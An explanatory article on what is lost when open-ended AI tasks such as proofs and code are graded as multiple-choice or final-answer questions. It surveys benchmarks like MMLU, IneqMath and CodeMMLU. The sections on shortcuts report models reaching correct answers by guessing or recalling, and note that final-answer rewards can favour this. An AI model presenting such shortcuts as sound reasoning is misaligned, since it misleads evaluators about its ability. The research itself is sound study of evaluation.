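# What is lost when open-ended AI tasks are turned into multiple-choice questions for checking

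## Why open-ended work is turned into multiple choice

In an open-ended task, a system produces its own answer, such as a proof, a program, an essay or a number. A multiple-choice question comes with a fixed list of options, one of which the question's author has marked correct. Test writers call the question text the stem, the correct option the key and each wrong option a distractor. Researchers often want to know how well language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handle open-ended work in medicine, law or mathematics, but test them with multiple-choice questions instead. Developers also use these questions in training, where the model earns a reward for a correct choice. They are used in place of open-ended tasks mainly because open-ended answers are hard to grade.

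### The checking problem

In a school reading exercise set when recipients paid the postage on letters, a girl hands a letter back to the mailman. She says she cannot afford it, but signs her fiancé put on the envelope have already told her his news. The exercise asks why she handed the letter back. "She had already known what was written in the letter" is correct, as are "the signs on the envelope told her the news" and more other wordings than anyone could list. Grading a free answer means deciding whether it is one of these correct answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) state the problem formally in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. If S is the set of all responses a model could give, and A is the subset that answers the question correctly, the grader has to decide whether a response R is in A.

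How much work that takes depends on the set. If A holds a single string of characters, a computer can compare R with it character by character. In mathematics A may be infinite, since 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 are all the same answer, but software can often use the rules of algebra to show that two expressions are equal. Ordinary prose has no such rules. One older method was to score a response by the words it shared with a known correct answer. This fails badly in the letter example. "She had not known what was written in the letter" is false but reuses nine of the ten words of the correct answer, while "the signs on the envelope told her the news" is true but shares only the word "the". Human experts would judge both correctly, but they are slow and expensive. A second language model can now compare the response with the correct answer, a method called answer matching, but for most of the history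 of these tests no model was good enough at it.

All of this also assumes that every answer is clearly either in the set A or outside it. Two competent graders may disagree about whether a given essay on the causes of a war belongs in A.

Multiple choice removes this difficulty by changing what the system receives. Along with the question, the system is given one acceptable answer, the key, and several unacceptable ones, the distractors, and it scores only if it returns the key. Only one answer is now acceptable, so grading means comparing two letters. The system may not have to write anything. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the MMLU test, looked at the probability a model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and counted the most likely letter as the model's answer.

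### Generation, verification and discrimination

Changing the input also changes the task. Generation means producing a correct answer from the question alone. Verification means deciding whether one proposed answer to a question is correct. Discrimination means picking the correct answer from a list that is certain to contain it.

To generate an answer to 17 × 24, a system has to do the multiplication, or something equivalent to it, and write 408. A system that discriminates between answers might instead be given the options 408, 391, 410 and 435. It can pick the right one without multiplying 17 by 24, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. Since 7 × 4 = 28, the answer has to end in 8, and 408 is the only option that does.

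The same trick can't confirm an answer on its own, because 418 also ends in 8 and is wrong. It works on the list because one of the four numbers is guaranteed to be right. A more careful author could block this shortcut by using 398, 418 and 428 as the distractors, but another would remain. Since 24 is a multiple of 3, the product must be too, and 408 is the only one of those four numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 3.

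Chandak and colleagues compare these abilities by asking what else a system could do if it performed one of them perfectly. A perfect verifier can always discriminate, by checking the options one at a time and returning the one that passes. The reverse does not necessarily hold, because discrimination is defined only for lists that contain a right answer. Discrimination is therefore the easier of the two in principle, whatever the subject.

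Generation can be harder or easier than verification. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can generate it can also verify a proposed answer by comparing the two. Someone who can only verify would have to try candidates until one passed. If they drew candidates at random, they would need |S|/|A| tries on average, where |S| is the number of possible responses and |A| is the number of correct ones. That is 900 tries for 17 × 24, drawing from the three-digit numbers, and two for "write down an odd number". Generation therefore gets easier as the set of acceptable answers grows, and it can become easier than verification. For example, someone asked for two networks with different structures can draw one with three links and another with four, but deciding whether two large networks drawn by someone else share a structure is a much harder computation.

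So we can't assume that recognising a good answer is always easier than writing one. But multiple choice only requires telling one particular right answer from a few particular wrong ones, which is a narrower task than recognising a good answer. Its difficulty depends heavily on which wrong answers the author chose.

### Where the format came from

Multiple choice began as a way to make teachers' marking more consistent. Frederick Kelly, an American educator, wrote his 1914 doctoral dissertation on how much teachers' marks varied. According to Davidson's *A Short History of Standardised Tests*, he also thought marking took up too much of a teacher's time. He designed the Kansas Silent Reading Test to solve both problems. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, date the test to 1915, and Kelly presented it in a journal article in February 1916. One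 item asked pupils to circle the fruit with the thinner peel, apples or oranges. Another listed a cow, a tiger, a rat and a wolf and asked which was useful on the farm. A pupil who underlined the cow instead of circling it got no marks.

Kelly wanted that strictness because it left the marker nothing to decide, so any two markers would quickly arrive at the same score. But somebody still had to judge which animals count as useful before any pupil saw the paper. When people call multiple choice objective, they are describing the marking. The question writer's choice of the correct answer and the wrong options is still subjective.

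Many educators immediately objected. According to Davidson, they argued that essays showed organisation, logic and the connections between facts, and that the new test rewarded remembering isolated facts. Chandak and colleagues note that Kelly himself later warned that such tests reduced learning to finding shortcuts.

Multiple choice won out because it made testing practical at scale. During the First World War the US Army tested the intelligence of some 1.7 million men. Most parts of its main written test, the Army Alpha, were multiple choice, although a few required short free answers. Carl Brigham, a psychologist on the programme, then adapted the Army Alpha into the Scholastic Aptitude Test, or SAT. The American colleges that used it had relied on essay examinations since 1901, and in the 1920s some were complaining that the scoring was subjective. Clauser and colleagues record that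 the first SAT, in 1926, gave students 97 minutes to answer 315 questions. Machines soon took over the marking, including one IBM sold from 1937 that detected pencil marks electrically. According to the patent application for a later optical scanner, quoted in Audrey Watters's *multiple choice testing machines* (Hack Education, 2015), the scanner could do in days or even hours what had taken weeks and a staff of fifty to a hundred.

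Computer scientists adopted the format for much the same reasons. In the early 2010s they wanted to know whether programs could understand a text, and a program's own account of what it had read was no easier to grade than a pupil's. One of the first tests, QA4MRE, had 240 expert-written questions on technical documents, according to *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020). *MCTest* (Richardson, 2013) offered 2,000 questions on 500 children's stories. Richardson argued that multiple choice could test advanced abilities such as causal reasoning and "still provide a clear metric". *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) took nearly 100,000 questions, including the one about the girl and the letter, from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren.

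*RACE* also shows that multiple choice can allow a wider range of questions than grading by word overlap, an advantage the format's critics tend to overlook. The main rival format at the time asked a program to mark the stretch of the passage that contained the answer, which ruled out any question whose answer the passage did not state word for word. Because the options in *RACE* could be worded freely, Lai and colleagues could include questions about the best summary of a passage or its author's attitude. Multiple choice still drew early criticism. The 2016 paper that introduced *NewsQA*, a competing test, described the short list of candidate answers in *MCTest* as "a crutch".

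MMLU came next, with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law, many of them from practice papers for human exams. Hendrycks and his coauthors explained that they chose multiple choice because it was simple to score. Some of their colleagues thought the field would move towards testing the text that models generate, but such text was notoriously hard to evaluate and had no standard metric. Anyone with access to a model could run MMLU and compare the result with everyone else's, with almost no grading work.

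### Chance accuracy

Random guessing earns some points on a multiple-choice test but almost none on an open-ended one. With k options, the expected score from guessing, called chance accuracy, is 1/k, which is 50% with two options, 25% with the four that MMLU uses, and 10% with ten. On open-ended questions, a random three-digit number has one chance in 900 of matching 17 × 24, and a random string of words has practically no chance of proving a theorem.

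Guessing raises multiple-choice scores and makes them vary by chance. A system that can answer 40 out of 100 four-option questions and guesses blindly at the other 60 should score 55 on average, because a quarter of its guesses will be correct. On 100 four-option questions, the smallest number in any MMLU subject's test set, pure guessing gives an average score of 25 with a standard deviation of a little over four, so a score of 30 in one subject is weak evidence that a model has any ability in it. On the full test of about 14,000 questions, the standard deviation is less than half a percentage point.

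The 1/k figure also applies only if the guesser can't rule out any options. Someone who notices only that 17 × 24 must be even can discard 391 and 435, which leaves a 50% chance of guessing correctly between 408 and 410.

### What the conversion can lose

The most obvious loss is that the system no longer has to produce an answer. It doesn't have to come up with 408, or with the idea for a proof, because the answer is already on the page. The score also doesn't show how the system reasoned, since the same letter earns the same mark whether the system multiplied, checked the last digit or guessed. And because a letter is either right or wrong, there is no equivalent of the eight marks out of ten that a human examiner might give a proof with one repairable gap.

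Multiple choice also loses information about mistakes, though less obviously, because a wrong option can record a mistake only if the question's author foresaw it. Suppose a system multiplying 17 by 24 forgets to carry the 2 from 7 × 4. It gets 48 instead of 68, adds 340, and arrives at 388. If it gave 388 as a free answer, an examiner could tell fairly precisely what went wrong. But 388 is not among the four options, so the system can tell that it has slipped, a clue it wouldn't get from an open-ended task. It may then try again and succeed, or it may choose the nearest option, 391, which is 17 × 23 and suggests quite a different error.

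Finally, some work has no natural multiple-choice version. A test maker can ask which of four summaries is best, but can hardly ask which of four novels the system would have written. If test makers drop the tasks they can't easily convert, the test covers a narrower range of work than they set out to measure, and readers can't tell this from the score.

### Flawed but partly repairable

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, make the fullest case against treating multiple choice as the standard format, though they don't call for abandoning it. They argue that "pick the best answer" is too rigid. It assumes one right answer even for questions of common sense, morals or culture that have several defensible ones, and it tests whether a model can judge answers when evaluators usually want to know whether it can produce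 them. They also argue that the format doesn't match how people use language models. By their count, multiple choice made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 79% of those on a popular public leaderboard, but they estimate that only about 7% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare anything. Drawing on education research, they add that multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, understanding and simple application, because questions that require analysis or creation are hard to write in that format.

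The objection that multiple-choice tests don't resemble real use is the weakest of these taken alone. A test can predict performance on work it doesn't resemble, and a model that chooses answers well might also write them well. Balepur and colleagues anticipate this argument and respond that models are often inconsistent between choosing and writing, so whether one predicts the other has to be measured.

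Other faults lie in particular collections of questions, and the proposed repairs come mostly from educational testing. Questions leak into the text that models learn from, so test makers should keep writing new ones. Some questions have no correct option or several, which the checklists used by professional question writers would catch. Patterns in the options can reveal the correct answer, and having the same person write the correct and incorrect options helps prevent this. Scoring can also discourage guessing. With four options, a penalty of a third of a point for each wrong answer makes a blind guess worth zero on average, the same as leaving the question blank. For tests that have become too easy, the proposed repair is item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test-taker's skill together with each question's difficulty. It can also help find faulty questions. If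 weak models get a question right and strong models get it wrong, the option marked correct is probably wrong.

None of these repairs makes the model produce an answer instead of choosing one. To do that, Balepur and colleagues suggest either removing the options and asking for a short answer, or keeping them and asking the model to justify its choice, so that a good argument for a wrong option can earn partial credit. They would keep ordinary multiple choice for reading comprehension and for judging objective facts. They concede that human or model ratings of free responses are closer to real use, but say such ratings are hard to extend to every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to game. They advise anyone building a new test to decide first what ability it should measure and, if that ability is itself a practical task such as coding, to have the model do that task.

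## Turning a proof into a question with a fixed answer

Proofs are especially hard to check, because one false step can invalidate an otherwise correct proof and most statements have several valid proofs. Test makers who want automatic marking therefore ask a related question with a single right answer. They may ask for the result the proof would establish, the sign in an inequality, the line of a finished proof that uses a particular assumption, or the right order for a set of shuffled lines.

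### Asking only for the result

Some problems already have a fixed answer. Problem 2 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils, asks for all positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every sufficiently large n. The only solution is a = b = 1. Anyone who tries small numbers will notice that this pair works, since both expressions then equal 2, and may guess that no other pair does. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving that no other pair works, and the answer doesn't show whether the solver has done that.

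*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the marking scheme for a contest problem that asks whether a certain set of integers is finite. Under that scheme, a correct yes or no on its own earns 0 points out of 7, while a test that checked only the final answer would give it full marks.

Other problems already state the result, so there is no final answer to ask for. In one, the task is to prove that, for fixed k and d and all large enough odd n, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d. A test maker who needs a final answer has to rewrite this problem or leave it out.

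A correct result therefore shows only that the system reached a true statement. It is stronger evidence of sound reasoning when the answer is hard to guess, so a long formula counts for more than "yes" or a small whole number.

### Choosing a relation or a constant

Inequalities are easier to convert. Take the problem "prove that a² + b² ≥ 2ab for all real numbers a and b". The one-line proof is that (a − b)² can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0. As a multiple-choice question, the problem becomes "which sign belongs between a² + b² and 2ab: ≥, ≤ or =?" Setting a = 1 and b = 2 gives 5 on the left and 4 on the right, which rules out ≤ and =. The solver can therefore find the correct answer from one pair of values, without needing to think of (a − b)².

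More options make this harder. Suppose the list also includes >, < and "none of the above". Setting a = b = 1 gives 2 on both sides, which rules out >. Only a proof can then decide between ≥ and "none of the above", because an untested pair might reverse the sign. The solver can still guess ≥, but such guesses are sometimes wrong. If the question compares x² with x for positive x, the values 1, 2 and 3 all fit ≥, but x = ½ does not, because x² is then ¼. The correct answer is therefore "none of the above".

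The test maker can also ask for the best constant, here the largest C for which a² + b² ≥ C·ab holds for all positive a and b. This question has a fixed answer but no options. Setting a = b = 1 shows that C can't be more than 2. The solver also has to show that 2 works for every pair, which is the original inequality. But a solver who suspects that a = b is the extreme case can answer 2 without proving it.

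### What happened when judges read the steps

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces IneqMath, a test built from these two forms. Medallists at IMO level wrote 200 new problems for it, of which 96 ask for a constant and 104 ask for a relation from six options. For training, language models rephrased proofs from two advanced textbooks as 1,252 more questions, and human experts corrected them. Sheng and colleagues argue that the rephrased problems keep the core reasoning, since a full solution still needs the same theorems. To check whether models gave full solutions, they told each model to solve the problem in rigorous steps and graded the steps as well as the answer.

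One language model checks the final answer against the correct one, accepting equivalent forms such as 1/√2 and √2/2. Four more judges, also language models, each look for one kind of fault in the working:

- a general claim that rests on a few examples
- a missing or unjustified step
- a rounded value, such as 1.414 for √2, where the argument needs an exact one
- an arithmetic error, which the judge looks for by turning the calculations into Python code

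A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five checks. Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models, and scores fell steeply when grading included the steps.

| Model | Correct final answer | Correct answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |

Grok 3 mini had the largest fall, 65.5 percentage points. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 is more informative, because their final-answer scores are almost the same but o3 gave a sound solution seven times as often.

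These results depend on how accurate the judges are. On a set of solutions labelled by humans, the arithmetic judge was right 71% of the time, while the other three step judges scored between 91% and 96%. The arithmetic judge can't explain the fall in scores, because it failed only 6.8% of solutions on average. The judge for missing steps failed 85%. It passed only 19.5% of Grok 3 mini's solutions, so that check alone would have lowered the model's score by at least 52 points. A more serious worry is that this judge penalises omitted steps as well as false ones, and some models may have been able to justify steps they didn't write out.

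The main run also limited the reasoning models to 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, which lowered some models' scores. With a higher limit, o3's score levelled off at about 31%, but o1's stayed at 8.0%.

Models did worse on the multiple-choice half of the test, averaging 39.0% on the relation problems compared with 47.4% on the constants, which came without options. Always picking the most common relation would have scored 26.0%.

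### Shortcuts in newer models

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics, physics and chemistry. It looked for correct answers that a model had reached by guessing, searching or recalling a formula at the step the problem was meant to test. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the percentage fitted, and never checked the other candidate salts.

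The main set contained 3,528 solutions by eleven models to olympiad-level problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions. Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions as clean or as shortcuts. Ren and colleagues used these labels to tune a panel of three language models, which then judged the rest by majority vote, with no model judging its own solutions.

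The panel found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. In the main set, GPT-4.1, an older model included for comparison, reached 44.1% of its correct answers by a shortcut, the highest share of the eleven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly, but only 38.0% correctly and without a shortcut. Newer versions generally took fewer shortcuts. The rate fell from 49.5% with GPT-5.1 to 37.0% with GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% with Claude Opus 4.7, but rose to 35.2% with Claude Opus 4.8.

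Ren and colleagues also told three of the models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts changed little, from 34.7% to 31.3%. This suggests that the models mostly had no sound derivation to use in place of a shortcut. However, the instructions and the panel were based on the same expert labels, so the experiment isn't a fully independent check on the panel.

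The general pattern is believable, but the rate for any one model could be too high or too low. The panel agreed with the experts only about 75% of the time, each solution had just one expert label, and about 3% of the sampled problems were themselves faulty. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. With those error rates, however, the panel would overcount whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions are shortcuts, which may be true of the stronger models. A separate correction, made with an earlier single judge, raised the estimates for three leading models in every subject, though.

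The definition of a shortcut is also debatable. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. A model estimated that the primes must lie near 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and found them. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so multiplying the six primes together proves the answer. The count of shortcuts therefore includes both answers that the model never justified and answers that it justified in a way the question writer didn't want.

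The two studies use different problems and measure different things, since a numerical search can pass every step check and still count as a shortcut. That makes it hard to say whether the gap has closed since IneqMath, but a substantial gap remained in the 2026 models that Ren and colleagues tested. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report a similar difference for a small model they trained specifically to write proofs. It scored 68% on a set of olympiad problems with final answers and 40% on a set that required proofs. With a much larger reasoning budget, it scored 77% and 57%. Some of that difference may come from difficulty, since the two sets contain different problems.

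Training on final answers alone may be part of the cause, since a lucky guess earns the same reward as a derivation. Qu and colleagues note that earlier models trained this way often took shortcuts to correct answers.

### Questions about a finished proof

A test maker can also print the whole proof and ask about it. Bickerton and Sangwin (2020), in *Practical Online Assessment of Mathematical Proof*, did this with first-year university students. They used a proof that a sequence of numbers converges if it keeps increasing but never passes some fixed bound. They split the proof into eight numbered lines and asked where it used each assumption and where it used the completeness axiom, which guarantees that a non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound.

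Of 344 students, 303 found the line that used the assumption that the sequence increases, 261 found the first use of boundedness, and 243 found the completeness axiom. A colleague objected that a "test-wise" student could find the boundedness line without following the proof, because it is the first line containing the word "bounded". Bickerton and Sangwin partly accepted this. The same trick works for "increasing", which appears in only one line, but not for the completeness axiom, because they had deliberately removed its name from the proof. The axiom question had the fewest correct answers, which fits the objection, but the axiom may also be harder, and the data can't show how many students were matching words. At least 78 students got the boundedness question wrong despite the clue.

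Another question showed a false proof and asked which line contained the error. About 48% of students chose the right line. They also explained their choice in their own words, but the automatic marking covered only the choice. In many cases the choice was right but the explanation was wrong, or the reverse.

A student who answers such a question correctly has found a particular feature of the proof, by understanding it or by spotting a cue, but might not have been able to write the proof. But these questions can reveal gaps that a written proof would hide, since a student can memorise a proof without knowing what each assumption is for. When Bickerton and Sangwin asked what it means for a sequence to be bounded, only 85 of the 344 students picked exactly the two correct statements from a list of five.

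### Putting the lines in order

The teaching tool Proof Blocks requires more of students, who see the lines of a proof in shuffled order and drag them into place. One example in *Proof Blocks* (Poulsen, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2022) is a proof that the set of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is the same size as the set that also includes 0 and 1. The proof defines a function from each set into the other that never sends two numbers to the same number. By a standard theorem, the sets are therefore equal in size.

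Lines 1 to 3 deal with one function, lines 4 to 6 with the other, and line 7 draws the conclusion. Accepting only the order 1 to 7 would be unfair, because a student could just as well start with line 4. The teacher records which lines each line depends on, which forms a dependency graph. Line 2 depends on line 1, line 3 on line 2, line 5 on line 4, line 6 on line 5, and line 7 on lines 3 and 6. The computer accepts any order in which every line comes after the lines it depends on. For proofs with separate cases, it can also require the student to finish one case before starting another.

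In this example, 20 of the 5,040 possible orders are correct, so a random order has one chance in 252. The teacher can also add decoy lines that don't belong in the proof. One decoy here sends every number in the larger set to itself, which fails because 0 and 1 aren't in the smaller set. With three decoys, a student who knows that the proof has seven lines but picks and orders them at random has one chance in 30,240 of being correct. Students can do much better than random because the wording gives them clues. A line beginning "Since f is injective" obviously comes after the line that shows f is injective, and the last line is marked as the end of the proof.

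A correct arrangement shows that the student can see which statements support which and, if there are decoys, can reject some false ones. It doesn't show that the student could have thought of the proof's main idea, because the statements provided already include it. In this proof, the main idea is the function (r + 1)/4, which squeezes the larger set into the smaller one.

The marking also depends on the teacher getting the graph right. Poulsen and colleagues found that teachers often add links that reflect style rather than logic. In a proof by induction, for example, mathematicians usually prove the first case before the general step, but the logic often doesn't require that order. A decoy that is true but unnecessary also causes trouble, because a student can include it and still have a valid proof.

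In exams, Poulsen and colleagues found that these problems gave teachers about as much information about a student's knowledge as written proofs did, though they were easier. Proof Blocks may also help students learn faster. *Efficiency of Learning from Proof Blocks Versus Writing Proofs* (Poulsen, Gertner and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised trial in which 332 students received lecture notes on proof by induction, then practised by arranging lines, writing proofs, or doing some of each. A week later, they all took a test that required written proofs. Scores rose by 35.0 points out of 100 in the Proof Blocks group and 33.4 in the writing group, but practice took an average of 11 minutes in the first group and 43 in the second.

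The trial doesn't establish that either kind of practice helped, because every student had read the same notes and no group went without practice. The notes may have produced the whole improvement, in which case the trial shows only that one kind of practice took 11 minutes and the other 43. If the practice did help, the result is strong support for the converted task, since the test was open-ended.

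### Marking the proof itself

Graders can also keep the proof and mark it against a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria. Ma and colleagues tested how well a language model could grade this way. They collected 435 proofs that three models had written for 145 contest problems, and human experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. A language model drafted a rubric for each problem from known solutions. In one rubric, reducing the problem to a simpler case earns one point, and each of the next three steps earns two.

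Their best grader, ProofGrader, reads the proof alongside a known solution and the rubric, and takes the median score from five runs of o3. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. It gave 10.8% of proofs more than one point too many and 12.2% more than one point too few. Two experts scoring the same proof were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

Some proofs scored too high because their layout followed the rubric, even though the central claim was false, while others scored too low because the writer made a false start before giving a correct proof. Without the known solution and rubric, o3 overrated the weakest proofs by 1.7 points on average. It gave one of them 7 out of 7, though it had scored the same proof 1 when it had both.

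Ma and colleagues also measured the value of partial credit. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used different graders to pick the best. ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14 points, close to the 4.62 that perfect choices would have earned. Picks by a simpler grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, partly because it couldn't rank proofs with the same label.

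Rubrics can also supply a training reward. Qu and colleagues trained their model on rubric scores from a language model, without first turning the proofs into questions with fixed answers. The test described on AIMS's *MathArena* page mixes methods, checking the final answer where a problem has one and using judges to grade written proofs criterion by criterion.

No judge has to assess the steps of a formal proof. The writer states the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The system still has to produce the whole proof, and the program accepts any valid one, even one nobody foresaw. To prove a² + b² ≥ 2ab, the system would have to supply the fact that (a − b)² is never negative, or some other valid argument, because testing values would not prove it.

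The program can't check whether the formal statement matches what the writer meant. If someone wants to prove the inequality for all real numbers but types it for whole numbers, the program will accept a valid proof of the weaker fact. Translating an ordinary written proof into formal language can also introduce errors, and Ma and colleagues described automatic translation in 2025 as brittle and extremely challenging. A model can avoid that step by writing its proof in the formal language from the start, but the program still gives no partial credit, so a proof with one repairable gap fails.

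## Turning code and long answers into options

Programs are easier to check than proofs because a computer can run them. If a task asks for a function that sorts a list, a grader can run the function on a few lists and see whether they come out in order. Test makers still turn coding tasks into multiple-choice questions. Manh, Chau and colleagues (2024) compiled nearly 20,000 of them for *CodeMMLU* and give two reasons for doing so. Running code can only grade tasks for which someone has written good checks, and a model that writes a correct program may only be repeating one from its training data.

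### One function, three questions

Suppose the task is to write a function that counts how often a number in a list is larger than the number just before it. For the list 3, 5, 5, 2, 8 the answer is 2, because the list rises from 3 to 5 and from 2 to 8. One solution in the programming language Python is:

```python
def count_rises(xs):
    count = 0
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        if xs[i] > xs[i - 1]:
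            count += 1
    return count
```

The loop compares each number with the one before it, so it starts with the second number, which is at position 1 because Python counts list positions from 0.

A test maker can turn this into a completion question by showing the description and the first two lines, then offering four versions of the rest. One is the code above. The three wrong versions might make these changes:

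- use >= in place of >, which counts 5 followed by 5 as a rise and returns 3
- stop the loop one step early, which misses the rise from 2 to 8 and returns 1
- start the loop at position 0, which also compares the first number with the last, because Python reads position −1 as the end of the list

The version that starts at position 0 still returns 2 for this list, since 3 is not larger than 8. For the list [5, 1], it returns 1 instead of 0.

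A model writing the function from scratch has to notice that it must choose how to treat equal neighbours. The multiple-choice version reveals this by showing > and >= side by side. It also lets the model check a short list of options and discard the ones that fail.

Manh and colleagues built their completion questions from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests. A language model wrote wrong solutions, and the researchers kept those that ran but passed fewer than half of the tests. This guarantees that the distractors are wrong, but it also removes some of the best ones, because bugs that rarely cause failures are the hardest to spot. For example, the version that starts at position 0 fails only when the first number is larger than the last, so it might pass most of the tests and be left out.

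The test maker can instead show two versions of the function, one with > and one with >=, and ask which fits the description. A related form shows the faulty version and offers several repairs. *CodeMMLU* has 76 such questions, based on a collection of small programs with known bugs. A programmer usually starts with a wrong result and has to find the line that caused it, but if every option changes the comparison, the options reveal that line.

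In the third conversion, the model sees the finished function and chooses what it returns for 3, 5, 5, 2, 8 from the options 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model has to follow the loop, but it doesn't need to know what the function is for. Because the answer is fixed, the test maker can drop the options and ask the model to type the number. Many of the 6,006 questions of this kind in *CodeMMLU* ask for less than the exact output, such as whether a program will run normally, crash or exceed its time limit.

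### Running the code instead

To grade a free answer, a computer runs the model's function and checks that it returns 2 for the list above, 0 for 5, 1 and 0 for an empty list. The following line, used as the whole body of the function, also passes:

```python
return sum(b > a for a, b in zip(xs, xs[1:]))
```

This line pairs each number with the next and counts the pairs in which the second number is larger. It passes the tests even though it looks nothing like the loop. In the multiple-choice version, a model that would have written this line has to judge four loops instead, and gets no credit for its different solution.

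Larger tasks lose more when they are turned into multiple-choice questions. SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, provides a snapshot of a real software project and a description of a problem. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) explains that the agent has to find the bug among thousands of files, write a fix and pass the project's own tests. *UTBoost* (2025) describes two groups of tests: those that failed before the fix and should now pass, and those that already passed and should still pass. The second group catches fixes that break other parts of the project. A question about one function with four options leaves out the search for the bug, the choice of design and the effect on other code.

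Tests have gaps too. If none of them includes a list such as 5, 1, they will accept the version that starts at position 0. They can also reject good work. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) found solutions that used a correct algorithm but failed because the tests were strict about input and output format. For example, a function that prints 2 instead of returning it would fail.

### HumanEval in both forms

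Because Manh and colleagues reused HumanEval problems, they could compare writing a solution with choosing one. Models often wrote working code for a problem but picked the wrong option, or picked the right option but failed to write working code. The researchers concluded that tests of code generation may overstate how well models understand code, partly because models may have seen the published solutions.

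The multiple-choice scores may instead understate what the models can do, and the same study provides good evidence for this. The researchers moved the correct option to each of the four positions. The last column below averages the four results.

| Model | Wrote working code | Key at A | Key at B | Key at C | Key at D | Average choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B Python | 40.5% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 14.0% | 0.6% | 26.2% |
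| Phind CodeLlama 34B | 72.0% | 6.1% | 90.9% | 75.0% | 46.3% | 54.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.2% | 22.6% | 74.4% | 72.0% | 63.4% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 80.5% | 78.1% | 71.3% | 70.1% | 75.0% |

CodeLlama 7B Python chose B almost regardless of what B contained, so its average score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. That score can't show whether the model could evaluate the options. The model still wrote working code for two problems in five.

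GPT-4o is better evidence for the researchers' view. Its score moved by only about ten points, so a preference for one letter can't explain why it wrote 90.2% of the programs correctly but picked the correct program in only 75.0% of the questions. It may have memorised some solutions. Comparing four similar programs may also be harder for it than writing one, which wouldn't mean that it failed to understand the program it wrote.

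The researchers' method of extracting answers may also have lowered some scores. They used a simple pattern search to find the chosen letter and marked any reply that didn't fit the pattern as unanswered. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 4.9% on the completion questions in the main results, far below chance, but between 62.8% and 73.8% in the experiment that moved the correct option. Replies that didn't fit the pattern most likely explain the lower score.

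*Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) found that every model it tested did worse at writing programs than at repairing them or explaining concepts. The best models earned only a B for writing, and several smaller ones did three or four letter grades worse at writing than at the other tasks. This suggests that models don't generally write code better than they understand it. However, the tasks used different problems, and the writing problems may have been harder.

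The *CodeMMLU* comparison therefore shows that multiple-choice and open-ended formats often give different results for 2024 models, but does not show that multiple choice measures understanding better. Two formats can also give different results on individual problems and still rank models in a similar order.

### Following a program and writing one

Asking a model to list the lines a program executes, in order, tests its understanding of code without answer options. When `count_rises` runs on the list 3, 5, the correct answer is 2, 3, 4, 5, 3, 6. Line 3 appears twice because the program returns to it to check whether the list has ended, then moves to line 6. *CoCoNUT* (Beger and Dutta, 2025) sets this task for solutions to 161 HumanEval problems. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, traced every test input correctly for 47% of the problems.

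Beger and Dutta then checked, for one model, Llama 3.1 70B, whether the problems it found hard to write solutions for were also the ones whose solutions it found hard to trace. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from −0.09 to 0.06, depending on the prompt and the set of tests. The model had failed to write solutions for 17% to 20% of the problems it failed to trace, compared with 19.6% of all the problems. Knowing that the model failed to trace a solution was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it could write one.

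This evidence is weaker than it looks. The model passed the tests on about four problems in five, so most problems tied as the easiest to write, leaving little variation in difficulty to rank. Longer traces were also harder, and the larger models' accuracy dropped sharply beyond about 25 steps, so a model may fail a long trace because it loses track of the steps, even if it understands the code.

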